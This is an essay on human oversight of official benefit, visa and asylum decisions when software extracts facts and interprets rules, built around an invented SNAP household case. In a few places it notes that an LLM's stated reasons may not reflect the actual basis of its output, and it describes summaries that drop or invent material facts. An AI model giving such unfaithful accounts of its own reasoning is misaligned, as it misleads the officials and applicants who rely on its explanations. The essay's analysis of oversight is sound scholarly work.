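# Human oversight of official decisions when software reads the file and interprets the rules

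## How an official decision is made, and which parts software now does

Public authorities decide whether people get a benefit, a visa, asylum or a tax refund, and software now does part of the work behind many of those decisions. Laws and agencies often allow this on condition that a person decides, checks or can change the outcome, which lawyers and regulators call human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) covers 41 policy documents on the subject, 20 of which prohibit or restrict "solely" automated decisions. Those restrictions still leave a lot of room for software to prepare decisions that a person then approves.

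"A person decides" can describe very different amounts of work. The official who signs the decision, meaning the person with legal power to make it (such as a caseworker or visa officer), may have read the whole case file: every form, letter, interview transcript and medical or financial record about the applicant. Or software may have read the file, picked out the facts, matched them to a rule and drafted an answer, which the official skimmed and approved with a click.

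When software has read the file and the rule, the person who signs the decision may still have done the interpreting themselves, may have checked the software's interpretation, or may only have accepted responsibility for the result. You cannot tell which from the signature alone. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who thinks a human decision has moral worth because a human interprets the law and the file.

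### The steps of a decision

SNAP, the US food assistance programme that state agencies run under federal rules, is a convenient example because its regulations set out the procedure in detail. Under *Certification of Eligible Households*, part of the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, an applicant files and completes a form, attends an interview and has certain information verified. For the agency, this process involves roughly seven tasks.

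1. Gather documents. The agency collects the application, the interview notes, any letters and whatever other authorities hold. A SNAP application can be a paper document, an online one or a recorded conversation, and the agency checks what the applicant declares through computer matching programs.
2. Extract facts. Someone goes through the material and picks out what bears on the claim, such as age, income and who lives at the address. Most of the file drops out of view here.
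3. Enter data. The facts go into a form or a database with fixed fields. A field for household size takes a number and has no space for an explanation.
4. Find and interpret the rule. The official locates the provision, works out what its words mean and asks whether they cover the facts.
5. Weigh. Where pieces of evidence conflict, the official judges how much each should count.
6. Decide. The official settles on an outcome. Some rules dictate it once the facts are clear, while others leave discretion, which is room to choose between several lawful outcomes.
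7. Sign off and give reasons. Sign-off gives the decision legal effect, and a notice tells the applicant what the agency decided and why, so that they can contest it.

Officials don't work through this list in order. A caseworker needs some idea of the rule before they can tell which facts to extract, and if they find a contradiction at the fifth step, they may well go back to the first and telephone the applicant.

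### Four stages of automation

The standard way to describe which parts of a job a machine does comes from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems. An older scale had ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level. They offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

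An official decision fits the four stages roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens | Steps of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting and registering the raw material | Gathering documents, extracting facts, entering data |
| Information analysis | Drawing inferences from that material | Interpreting the rule, weighing the evidence |
| Decision selection | Choosing among the possible outcomes | Deciding to grant, refuse or ask for more |
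| Action | Carrying out the choice | Signing off, sending reasons, paying the benefit |

The model fits only loosely in places. Extraction counts as acquisition, but a summary that keeps one sentence of an interview and drops another already reflects a judgement about what matters. Deciding what a rule means can also decide the outcome, and then analysis and selection become a single step. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow critic, agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move beyond constrained, artificial situations. I would not use the table to predict a caseworker's behaviour, but it is adequate for showing which parts of a decision involve software.

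Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a system can handle the first two almost fully automatically and leave the last two to a person. That person formally makes the decision, but each stage relies on the output of the one before. An official who receives a one-page summary and a recommendation decides from that page whether to grant or refuse. Errors in early stages also affect later ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, examines a tool in which one module transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. The main risk it identifies is that transcription errors are more common for some applicants, which makes their evaluations inadequate. Someone who sees only the evaluation cannot detect those errors.

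*Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (Hofmann and Pflücke, 2024) describes automated decision-making as software that supports or replaces parts of human decision-making at various phases of a procedure. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) draws on Derya Ozkul's field research into European migration and asylum systems and finds that in most cases automation splits a decision into segments without replacing the human entirely.

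Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. The reply may have been literally true, since an officer could still decide every application, but the risk level determined how closely the officer scrutinised each one.

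### Three kinds of tool

"Software" covers systems that have little in common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes because research on AI in government often mixes them up. In its sample of much-cited papers, 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than that system could support. Three groups are enough to examine who interpreted the rules: fixed rule engines, statistical scores and large language models.

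A rule engine applies rules that people have written in code. Examples include the eligibility platforms of several US states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. Somebody interpreted the regulation once, for every future applicant, when writing the code. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, failures in these platforms typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy distortions built into the software. Experts can in principle read the code, but thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind. Even a rule that is easy to read can have unintended effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

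A statistical scoring model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to rate a new one. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which is simple enough that auditors can inspect how much each variable contributes to the score. More complex models are hard even for experts to inspect. With either kind of model, the score is an estimate rather than an interpretation of a legal rule, so an official still has to work out what should follow from it under the law.

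Large language models (LLMs) are systems trained on text that generate summaries, answers and drafts. They differ from other software used in official decisions because an agency can give one a scanned handwritten letter and the text of a regulation, and get back an account of how the rule applies to a particular person. The model interprets the rule afresh in each case, in fluent prose much like an official's. Its interpretation can be badly wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models that had not been tested enough for the job, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues also warn that an LLM's explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its output, so persuasive reasons are weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

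Agencies can chain these tools, with an LLM extracting facts for a rule engine to process. They can also connect an LLM to databases and other software so that it can carry out a series of steps. Developers call such a system an agent. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction.

### Deciding each case and supervising a system

The human's role varies, as does the software's. A human "in the loop" approves or makes each decision, while a human "on the loop" watches a system that decides by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. The distinction is useful here because a person can control one of these steps while software handles the others.

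Two European border systems differ in whether a person decides every application. As Palmiotto describes the legislation, a caseworker manually processes every application in the Visa Information System after an automated risk assessment. Under the rules for ETIAS, the travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, the system issues the authorisation automatically if its checks produce no hit. If there is a hit, people in a national unit decide. Norway's immigration directorate takes a similar approach to family immigration and citizenship, where software can grant applications and caseworkers assess the rest. Officials therefore make the refusals in ETIAS and the Norwegian system, but many applicants succeed without an official looking at their case.

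The two kinds of overseer also have different powers. In the example from *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the person overseeing an individual case can ignore the evaluation module and assess that applicant independently, while the person overseeing the system can stop the module for everybody. But the person overseeing the system may never open a file, and so may play no part in assessing any individual applicant's circumstances.

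Even a caseworker who formally decides each case may have less freedom than that role implies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool, with participants who included staff from an ombudsman's office and a civil society organisation. The public algorithm register presents the caseworker as having the final say, but one participant pointed out that it could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide: they may be short of time, and disagreeing with Avola may mean writing a justification that quality assurance staff then check. In one error the study maps, Avola bases its recommendation on out-of-date citizen data and the caseworker approves it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, perhaps because the tool seems simply to implement the law. Participants and researchers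 identified these risks, but the study does not show how often they occur.

### Ms A's application

An invented case illustrates the steps. Ms A is 67 and lives with her 40-year-old daughter. She applies for SNAP as a household of one. Her interview notes say that she cooks for herself most days. A letter in the file says that the family eats together.

Ms A's household determines whose income the agency counts. Mass Legal Services' *What is a SNAP household or assistance unit?* explains that SNAP looks at whether people who live together customarily buy and prepare food together. If Ms A and her daughter form one household, the daughter's income counts. Cash assistance programmes instead consider who has legal responsibility for whom, and the guide notes that this difference can confuse both applicants and advocates.

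The federal definition of a household is in section 273.1 of Title 7 (eCFR, as of August 2026). Someone who lives with others is a separate household if they are "customarily purchasing food and preparing meals for home consumption separate and apart from others". People who live together are one household if they "customarily purchase food and prepare meals together for home consumption". The section doesn't specify how many meals count as "customarily". It does set a meal threshold for a different purpose, treating people as residents of an institution if the institution provides over half of their three daily meals.

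Certain relatives who live together count as one household even if they buy and prepare meals separately. These include spouses, and parents with a child under 22. Ms A's daughter is 40, so this rule does not cover them. Another rule applies to some people aged 60 or over who cannot buy and prepare meals because of a permanent disability. They may count as a separate household even if they eat with the others, unless the others' income exceeds 165 percent of the poverty line. Ms A is old enough for this rule, but she cooks, according to her interview notes.

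The remaining cases fall under the general definition of a household. Where the federal provisions do not clearly address a situation, a state agency may apply its own policy, as long as it does so fairly, equitably and consistently throughout the state. States also reword the definition for caseworkers. In Connecticut's manual, the test is whether people "share food", and an intention to buy and prepare food separately is enough to make someone a separate household, even if they can only carry it out once they receive SNAP.

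## Why human interpretation is said to matter, and the case against

The federal definition of a household does not settle Ms A's case. Someone or something has to work out whether a woman who cooks for herself most days, in a family that eats together, "customarily" buys and prepares food apart from her daughter. According to one argument for human oversight, Ms A has a claim to have a person do this. The argument has six steps:

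1. Rules are general and cases are particular.
2. Applying a general rule to a particular case takes interpretation.
3. A public authority owes the person it decides about an interpreter who can understand the case and answer for the interpretation.
4. Software cannot be that interpreter.
5. So human oversight has moral worth because a human interprets the rule and the case.
6. A sign-off without human interpretation lacks that worth.

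Someone who thinks software can understand a case and answer for it could accept the first three steps but reject the fourth, which is easy to overlook, and so reject the conclusion. The conclusion also covers only the worth that comes from interpretation. A bare signature could lack that worth and still be useful, for example by giving Ms A a named official to complain about.

### Rules that leave a question open

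The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an "open texture". One of his examples is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Better drafting can't eliminate such cases, because legislators use general words and cannot foresee every combination of facts. Hart thought that officials then have to choose, guided by how closely the new case resembles the plain ones in relevant respects.

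Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that when the wording of a rule doesn't settle a case, judges look for the principle that best fits the existing rules and decisions and also shows them in their best moral light. He denied that judges simply make new law in such cases. An official who followed Dworkin would ask what the household rule is for. If its purpose is to group people who share the cost of food, who pays for the family dinners matters more than who sits at the table.

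Hart and Dworkin disagree about whether Ms A's case has a right answer before anyone decides it. On either account, the official has to judge something the text does not settle. Neither account shows that only a human could make that judgement. Hart's account also limits how far the argument reaches, because it treats many cases as plain. If Ms A lived alone, for example, it would be clear who was in her household.

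But whether a case looks plain depends on which facts the official deciding it sees. Without the letter about family meals, Ms A looks like a straightforward household of one. A summary that omits a single sentence can make a hard case look easy, and an official who reads only the summary won't know there was anything to interpret.

### What the authority owes the applicant

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases". He calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. This definition rules out statistical scores, because they generalise from past cases. Jorgensen makes a similar point about risk assessment in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. However carefully developers clean the data,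 a score measures how often something happened among other people who resemble the person being assessed. More data about that person would only make the comparison finer. A caseworker can notice a fact that no earlier case contained and ask whether it matters.

Human judgement doesn't fully meet this standard either. An experienced caseworker reads Ms A's file with hundreds of earlier files in mind, and is good at the job largely because of that experience. The contrast is also less clear for LLMs than for scores. An LLM has learned from a vast amount of other text, but it also processes this applicant's letter and may remark on an unusual fact in it. It is hard to tell from the output alone whether the LLM is assessing the case on its merits or making a very elaborate generalisation.

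US judges have invoked a related right, the right to be "treated as an individual", against statistical evidence. Jorgensen shows that this can't simply mean personalised treatment, since an algorithm can tailor a decision to more personal details than a judge could. Many moral theorists think it means responding to what the person has done instead of what similar people do. Dworkin, for instance, held that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction denies "his claim to equal respect as an individual". Jorgensen herself proposes that the right protects a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. This would permit predictive tools in principle, if the predictors are transparent and within people's control and any unavoidable burdens are fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She sets aside systems that decide whole cases, which are Binns's concern.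 Still, her account suggests that an authority could respect someone as an individual without giving them a human interpreter, so the third step needs other support.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a different kind of support in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). He argues that the rule of law requires not just clear rules but also hearings, where people can put evidence and arguments to someone who has to attend to them. Applying a law to a person is unlike deciding what to do with a derelict building, because the person has their own view of what happened and what the rule means. Ms A might explain that the family dinners are on Sundays and that she brings her own food. On Waldron's account, the official should treat her explanation as a reason to consider, not only as another data point.

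An LLM would probably change its output if someone added that explanation to the file. Defenders of the fourth step would say this is different from understanding her. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans, and that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and might never be. They also warn that automated decisions rely on quantifiable data, which can change the nature of the decision. In Ms A's case, the decision could rest on the number of shared meals per week, which is easy to process, rather than on why the household eats as it does.

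Rule engines and scoring systems fairly clearly cannot understand a case, but this is much less certain for LLMs. The claim that software cannot be held accountable for a decision does not depend on how capable it is. An agency can't discipline a program, and Ms A gains nothing if a program accepts responsibility, so this kind of accountability requires a person or an institution.

### A clerk who cannot change the outcome

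Having a person at the counter does not guarantee any of this. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be, two questions that people usually conflate.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
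| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

"Skeuomorphic" is a design term for a feature that survives as ornament after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. A chatbot that passes for human is one case of skeuomorphic humanity, and a real clerk can be another. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who tells a visitor that an insurance card must be on paper. The visitor argues, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception, so no argument could succeed. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think this kind of mismatch can alienate people and injure their dignity, and that it deprives them of a real chance to contest the decision. It also makes it harder for the public to debate how much automation it wants, since people cannot see how much there is.

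This is good evidence that a human presence can be empty, but it doesn't quite show that a signature is empty without interpretation. *Strange Loops* counts a human as involved if they have meaningful influence over particular cases, and an official who approves a draft without reading the file usually has the power to reject it. Part of the harm is also deception, which the agency could correct by telling Ms A that software had read her file and an officer had approved the result. Even then, nobody would have considered whether her Sunday dinners make her part of her daughter's household.

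### Interpretation without errors to catch

Another reason for human oversight is that people may catch the software's mistakes. A reviewer's value then depends on how many errors they prevent, and the agency should use a second program instead if it would catch more. The argument from interpretation is that even if the software never made a mistake, Ms A would still lack a person who had understood her case.

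*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human involvement by their causal role, not their moral worth. Involvement is constitutive, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without it. It is corrective, like a switch, if the system produces decisions by default and a human can prevent or change them. The older ten-level scale of automation puts a computer that acts only after human approval just one level away from one that acts unless a human vetoes it in time, but Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind.

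Catching errors is naturally a corrective role. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations and to intervene, if necessary, so as to reduce AI-induced risks substantially. Interpretation is not tied to the constitutive role in the same way, because a person's place in the causal chain doesn't show whether they interpreted anything. An official who must click "approve" before a decision can take effect has a constitutive role even if they have read nothing. A supervisor who opens a file and overturns an automatic refusal has interpreted the case, although their role is corrective.

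The two rationales also give different reasons for valuing a review that changes nothing. Suppose a reviewer reads Ms A's file, agrees with the software and leaves the decision unchanged. Baum and Laux note that if the output did not need the reviewer's approval, the review makes no causal difference to it. They still see a point in the review, because it certifies the output and the reviewer would have stopped a defective one. Someone who cares about errors would value the review because it might have caught one, while someone who cares about interpretation would value it because it gave Ms A what she was owed, whatever the chance of an error.

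### Doing, checking and answering

The third step of the argument concerns an interpreter who can understand the case and answer for the interpretation. This step can support demands that differ greatly in strength.

| Demand | What the official does for Ms A | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | Reads the notes and the letter, works out what "customarily" means and decides whether it covers her | Adopting the software's interpretation, even after some thought |
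| Checking | Compares the software's interpretation with the notes, the letter and the regulation before approving it | Confirming only that the software's summary and conclusion agree with each other |
| Answering | Takes responsibility, explains the decision if she challenges it and can reverse it | Signing a decision that nobody at the agency can explain |

Doing is the natural demand if you accept Binns's view of individual justice, since that view requires a human to judge the case on its merits. It also limits automation the most, leaving the agency with little more than software that collects and sorts documents.

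When an official checks the software's conclusion, Ms A gets someone who understands her case and agrees with the result. But the official starts from that conclusion, which creates a risk of automation bias. Checking may also save less time than agencies hope, because to find out whether a summary left out something important, the official has to read what it left out.

Having a person answer for decisions fits the way large institutions already work, since a minister answers for thousands of decisions they never saw. Answering for a decision takes more than signing it, because the person must be able to give reasons for it. When Ms A asks why her daughter's income counts, someone will have to read the letter and the regulation and work out whether the decision was right. In practice, then, the agency provides human interpretation on request. Applicants who don't know they can ask, or are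 too tired or frightened to, will never receive it.

This kind of answering may be enough to meet Waldron's argument about hearings if a prompt review afterwards is acceptable, but not if the applicant's explanation has to reach someone before the decision takes effect.

### Judging the decision by its output

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees with arguments of this sort because he thinks software should be judged by its output rather than its method. In *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), he argues that software which reliably wrote sound judicial opinions would be fit to serve as a judge, even if no human judgement lay behind them. He would still require the software to give reasons, because he expects that bare results would not be credible.

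Volokh proposes testing the software in a blind competition. The software and perhaps ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which came from the computer. The software passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. It doesn't have to match the best judge in the country, because courts couldn't fill every post with judges like that. For SNAP, the benchmark would be an ordinary caseworker with a queue of other files. Volokh also expects the software to be cheaper, faster and less prone to certain forms of bias, which would help poor and middle-class litigants in particular.

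For questions of law, the panel would judge an opinion by how persuasive it is. Volokh describes how courts could move gradually from there to an AI judge. Software first drafts opinions for human judges, and if the judges consistently find the drafts persuasive enough to adopt, the court lets the software decide. This is a problem for anyone who defends routine sign-off, because Volokh's proposal and the argument from interpretation both imply that a signature adds little when the official approves every draft. Volokh would remove the sign-off, whereas those who argue from interpretation would have the official go back to reading the file.

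Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) replies in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, not from the sort of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs. Volokh could answer that the written opinion contains the rationale. But as Rystrøm and colleagues warn, an LLM's explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its output. Human judges sometimes rationalise too, but a judge who signs an opinion has committed themselves to its reasons, and lawyers can quote those reasons back to them in later cases.

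A more practical problem is that an opinion can persuade because it leaves things out. A clear decision that granted Ms A's claim without mentioning the letter might well convince a panel. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test. That exception is large in benefits and asylum work, where much depends on what the file shows.

His test also depends on human interpretation, because the expert panel has to judge whether the software interpreted the law well. Some people must therefore keep the skill of interpreting it themselves. The test might justify letting software decide individual cases, but it could not justify losing everyone who can judge the software's work.

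### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks whether people have a right against machine decisions. He points out that such a right has to mean human judgement after the software has classified a particular person, because people are already involved in designing, training and testing every such system. He finds no general justification for a right to human judgement at that stage.

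Huq objects that defenders of human decisions assume, without showing it, that such decisions respect people's dignity. In mass systems such as welfare, going before a person may mean that a powerful stranger ranks you in a few minutes, airs your flaws and perhaps dislikes you. Some applicants might prefer an impersonal machine. Huq also doubts that human decisions are much easier to understand, and suspects that the wish for human contact may be a habit later generations won't share. These are fair points against anyone who thinks a human decision is automatically respectful. They count for less against Waldron, whose claim is about being heard, and who could say that a rushed and hostile interview isn't a proper hearing either. Huq admits he has no complete response to the view that the state's legitimacy rests on personal participation, though he doesn't find it compelling.

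Huq takes more seriously the possibility that people have information the software lacks. His example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. The software had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq doesn't dispute that this was good for Taylor, but he argues that human review across the whole system could still do more harm than good, because reviewers also change decisions that were right.

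A little arithmetic shows when this happens. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose that software gets 800 of 10,000 cases wrong and reviewers correct 400 of those errors. If they also wrongly change more than 400 of the 9,200 correct decisions, or about 4.3%, the agency ends up with more errors than it started with. If the software gets only 200 cases wrong and reviewers again correct half, they add more errors than they remove once they wrongly change more than about 1% of the correct decisions. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reviewers must make fewer mistakes to reduce errors overall when the software is more accurate.

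Huq takes his empirical evidence from criminal justice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. The probation studies bear more directly on error, because a prediction about reoffending can turn out to be false, while there is no similar test of whether a sentence was correct. Huq also notes that a disparity alone does not prove the arrangement is flawed. Neither kind of evidence concerns officials reading a file to decide what a rule means.

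He thinks limiting human review to people who lose wouldn't solve the problem. People with weak claims would appeal too, and wealth or education might be a better predictor of who appeals than the strength of the claim. This is a serious difficulty for answering as a form of oversight, because answering depends on people coming forward.

Huq also argues that human review often adds nothing because the law fixes in advance which facts count, and gives benefits eligibility as an example. Ms A's case suggests that he generalizes too quickly. SNAP has many fixed criteria, such as the age of a child who lives with a parent. But the rule that defines her household depends on the word "customarily", so an explanation of her Sunday dinners could well change the outcome.

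Similarly, he answers the demand for reasons by saying that designers build their reasons into the system beforehand. That is true of the rule, since the staff who coded the household test had reasons for coding it as they did. But they had never seen Ms A's letter, so they can't have had reasons about it.

Huq's case is strongest where software makes predictions, the main subject of his article. He accepts that someone could legitimately complain if an algorithm decided a question of "causal inference or normative reasoning", although he says the complaint would be about an unsuitable method, not accuracy. If Dworkin is right that interpreting a rule involves moral judgement, deciding what "customarily" means is such a question. The concession therefore leaves more room for the argument from interpretation than Huq's overall scepticism suggests. He would instead offer people a right to a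 "well-calibrated machine decision", with audits that test how the whole system performs.

### When human interpreters disagree

So far the comparison has favoured an official who reads the file with care. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often US asylum adjudicators grant claims. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. The court assigned cases largely by chance, so differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain the gap.

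If rules have an open texture, two conscientious judges will sometimes read the same evidence differently. But open texture affects cases at the edge of a rule, and a gap this wide means that the outcome of a very large share of the cases depended on which judge heard them. It is hard to maintain that both judges were assessing each applicant's case on its merits. At least one of them must have come to the file with a strong general attitude towards these claims.

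Binns treats consistency and non-discrimination as separate dimensions of justice that have to sit alongside individual justice, and he warns that uneven use of human judgement can create its own inequities. Consistency is also conceptually hard to reconcile with individual justice, which he describes as judging a case without comparing it to others, because consistency can't be assessed without comparing cases.

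A defender of human interpretation can say that judges still owe applicants individual justice, even if the Miami figures show them failing to provide it. That seems right, but the argument can then claim only that a human reader makes individual justice possible. Whether an applicant gets it depends on the judge's attitudes and on safeguards such as training, time and appeals. An authority that provides none of these safeguards can't defend its decisions just by saying that a human made them.

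Software could in principle treat similar cases more consistently, which would matter a great deal to someone facing the 5% judge. But it could also spread one mistaken interpretation across every case. If an LLM always took shared dinners to mean a shared household, it would be consistent but would refuse many people who qualify. An applicant before an unusually harsh judge may at least hope for a different judge on appeal, but an applicant refused by software has no such hope if the same software decides the appeal.

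### An index, a dictionary and a clerk

Officials have always had help with reading. If oversight becomes meaningless when software reads for an official, a critic can fairly ask whether the same is true when the official relies on an index, a dictionary or a human clerk.

An index shows that there is a letter on page 40, but the official still has to read it. A dictionary may define "customarily" as "usually". Both can mislead, and a letter that the indexer missed may never come to light. But neither applies the rule to Ms A's case, so the official still has to interpret the rule.

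Baum and Laux distinguish more generally between aids that supplement a person's judgement and aids that become part of it. They ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside their own reasoning about a defendant could have, and Baum and Laux call this complementary intelligence. They use the term hybrid intelligence for cases where the person could not have, such as a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. They stress that the distinction is a matter of degree.

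The test is useful but too lenient here. An official who reads a one-page summary could always have opened the file, so by this test their judgement might qualify as independent even if they never open a file in their career. The argument from interpretation depends on whether the official actually formed a view of the case from the material in the file.

The clerk is the hardest case of the three, because a clerk may read the whole file, interpret the rule and recommend an answer. An official who then signs has interpreted no more than one who signs an LLM's draft. Courts have long allowed officials to rely on clerks in this way, within limits.

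One possible answer is that the authority owes Ms A a human interpreter, who need not be the person who signs. The clerk has understood her case. The official can ask the clerk whether anything counted against the recommendation, and can expect the clerk to remember the letter and have a reason for discounting it. An LLM asked the same question will give a fluent reply, but the reply may not describe how the system produced its summary. The clerk also has professional duties and can refuse to put their name to a bad recommendation.

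This answer preserves the moral worth of the clerk's work, but it makes the worth of the official's signature depend on that work. If the clerk was Ms A's interpreter, the signature loses its moral worth when software replaces the clerk. A clerk who skims the file and pastes in a standard paragraph gives Ms A no more of what the argument values than software does. The argument requires someone in the authority to think about her case, and employing a human is necessary for that but does not guarantee it.

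### If the software is more accurate

Suppose careful testing showed that officials were wrong in 1,200 of every 10,000 cases and software in 800. Requiring officials to do all the interpreting would then produce 400 extra wrong decisions for every 10,000 cases. Some of the people affected would go without food assistance for months so that everyone could have a human reader. Ms A might sensibly choose a program that was more likely to get her claim right over a caseworker who understood her.

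I think this is a strong objection to doing as a universal requirement. A human reading may be worth something in itself, but it would have to be worth a lot to outweigh wrongful refusals on that scale. The objection is weaker against answering. Even the more accurate system, with an error rate of 8%, gets many cases wrong, and the people affected still need somebody who can explain the decision and correct it. Checking falls in between, and whether it helps depends on how many correct decisions the reviewers change to wrong ones.

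The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. The 1,200 human mistakes might be spread across all kinds of applicants, while most of the 800 software mistakes fell on older people who live with adult children. Huq treats this as a question of equity that accuracy can't settle. He points out that going back to human decisions might not solve it, since human errors can be just as uneven.

None of this matters unless someone can show that the software is more accurate. An evaluator can usually check Ms A's age or income against a fact, but there is no such fact to look up for the meaning of "customarily". *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* examines attempts to show that machine judges outperform human ones on a specified metric, and finds the method difficult to use in any particular area of law. Bail is the favourite example because it has measurable consequences, such as whether a defendant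 commits another crime. A household decision has no comparable event that later proves it right or wrong.

So the evidence that software is better will tend to be weakest in the cases that need the most interpretation, which are the ones that lead people to demand a human interpreter. An agency could get better evidence on these cases by asking several experienced officials to decide the same difficult files independently, with the full record and enough time, and then comparing the software's answers with theirs. This would also show how often the officials agree with each other. But it only works while the agency still employs people who can interpret the rules without the software's help.

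## Software that extracts and summarises the facts

The officials in a test like that would work from the full record. In everyday casework, software may have condensed the record before an official reads it. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has given its caseworkers a tool that summarises the transcripts of applicants' interviews. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, so a summary could save a lot of time, but caseworkers might then never read much of what the applicant told them.

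### How an LLM shortens a transcript

Older summarising programs mostly copied out the sentences that scored highest on some measure of importance. An LLM writes new text. It takes in the transcript together with an instruction, known as a prompt, and breaks both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come first in the summary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. For a transcript *x* and a prompt *p*, the probability of a whole summary *y* is the product of those steps:

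P(*y* | *x*, *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*, *p*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*, *p*) × …

When a language model summarises a file, it leaves out a fact by generating text about something else. It has no built-in step in which it lists every fact and rejects some, so a caseworker has no list of rejected facts to check. Developers can prompt the model to list the facts first, but it generates that list in the same way and can leave facts out of it too.

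Whether a fact is worth keeping depends on the rule the official will apply. If an applicant mentions that she buys her own bread, a housing officer can ignore it, but it could decide her SNAP claim. A model told only to pick out the key facts will tend to keep whatever usually counts as important in similar texts. If the prompt includes the rule, the model has to interpret the rule to select the facts. Either way, the model has done some of the interpretation before the official reads the summary.

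The problem is more serious in asylum cases. A UK caseworker first decides whether the applicant has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause them to fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if they return. An applicant might spend most of an interview on a land dispute and mention once that she has stopped attending a mosque, and that remark could be the basis of a valid claim.

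*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (Open Rights Group, 2026), a legal opinion on the Home Office's tools, quotes a Court of Appeal judge on the decision-maker's duty to take everything material into account: "no probabilistic cut-off operates here". A summary needs some kind of cut-off because it has to leave out part of the transcript. A caseworker who reads only the summary therefore can't be sure of having met this duty, however good the summary is.

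### Four kinds of error

An invention, often called a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the source. An omission leaves out something material. Overgeneralisation presents something that was true at certain times or under certain conditions as generally true. Loss of hedging presents a doubtful or second-hand statement as fact.

| Error | What it could look like in Ms A's case | Can an official detect it from the summary alone? |
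|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Her daughter buys all the food", when nobody said so | Only if it is implausible or contradicts another sentence |
| Omission | No mention that she cooks for herself most days | No, unless the official knows the rule and notices that a topic is missing |
| Overgeneralisation | "The family eats every meal together" | No, though a word like "every" might prompt a check |
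| Loss of hedging | "I think my daughter pays for most of it" becomes "Her daughter pays for the food" | No |

If the tool links each sentence of its summary to the source passage, the official can check for invented facts, overgeneralisations and dropped qualifications. The links won't reveal omissions, because a fact left out of the summary has no sentence to link.

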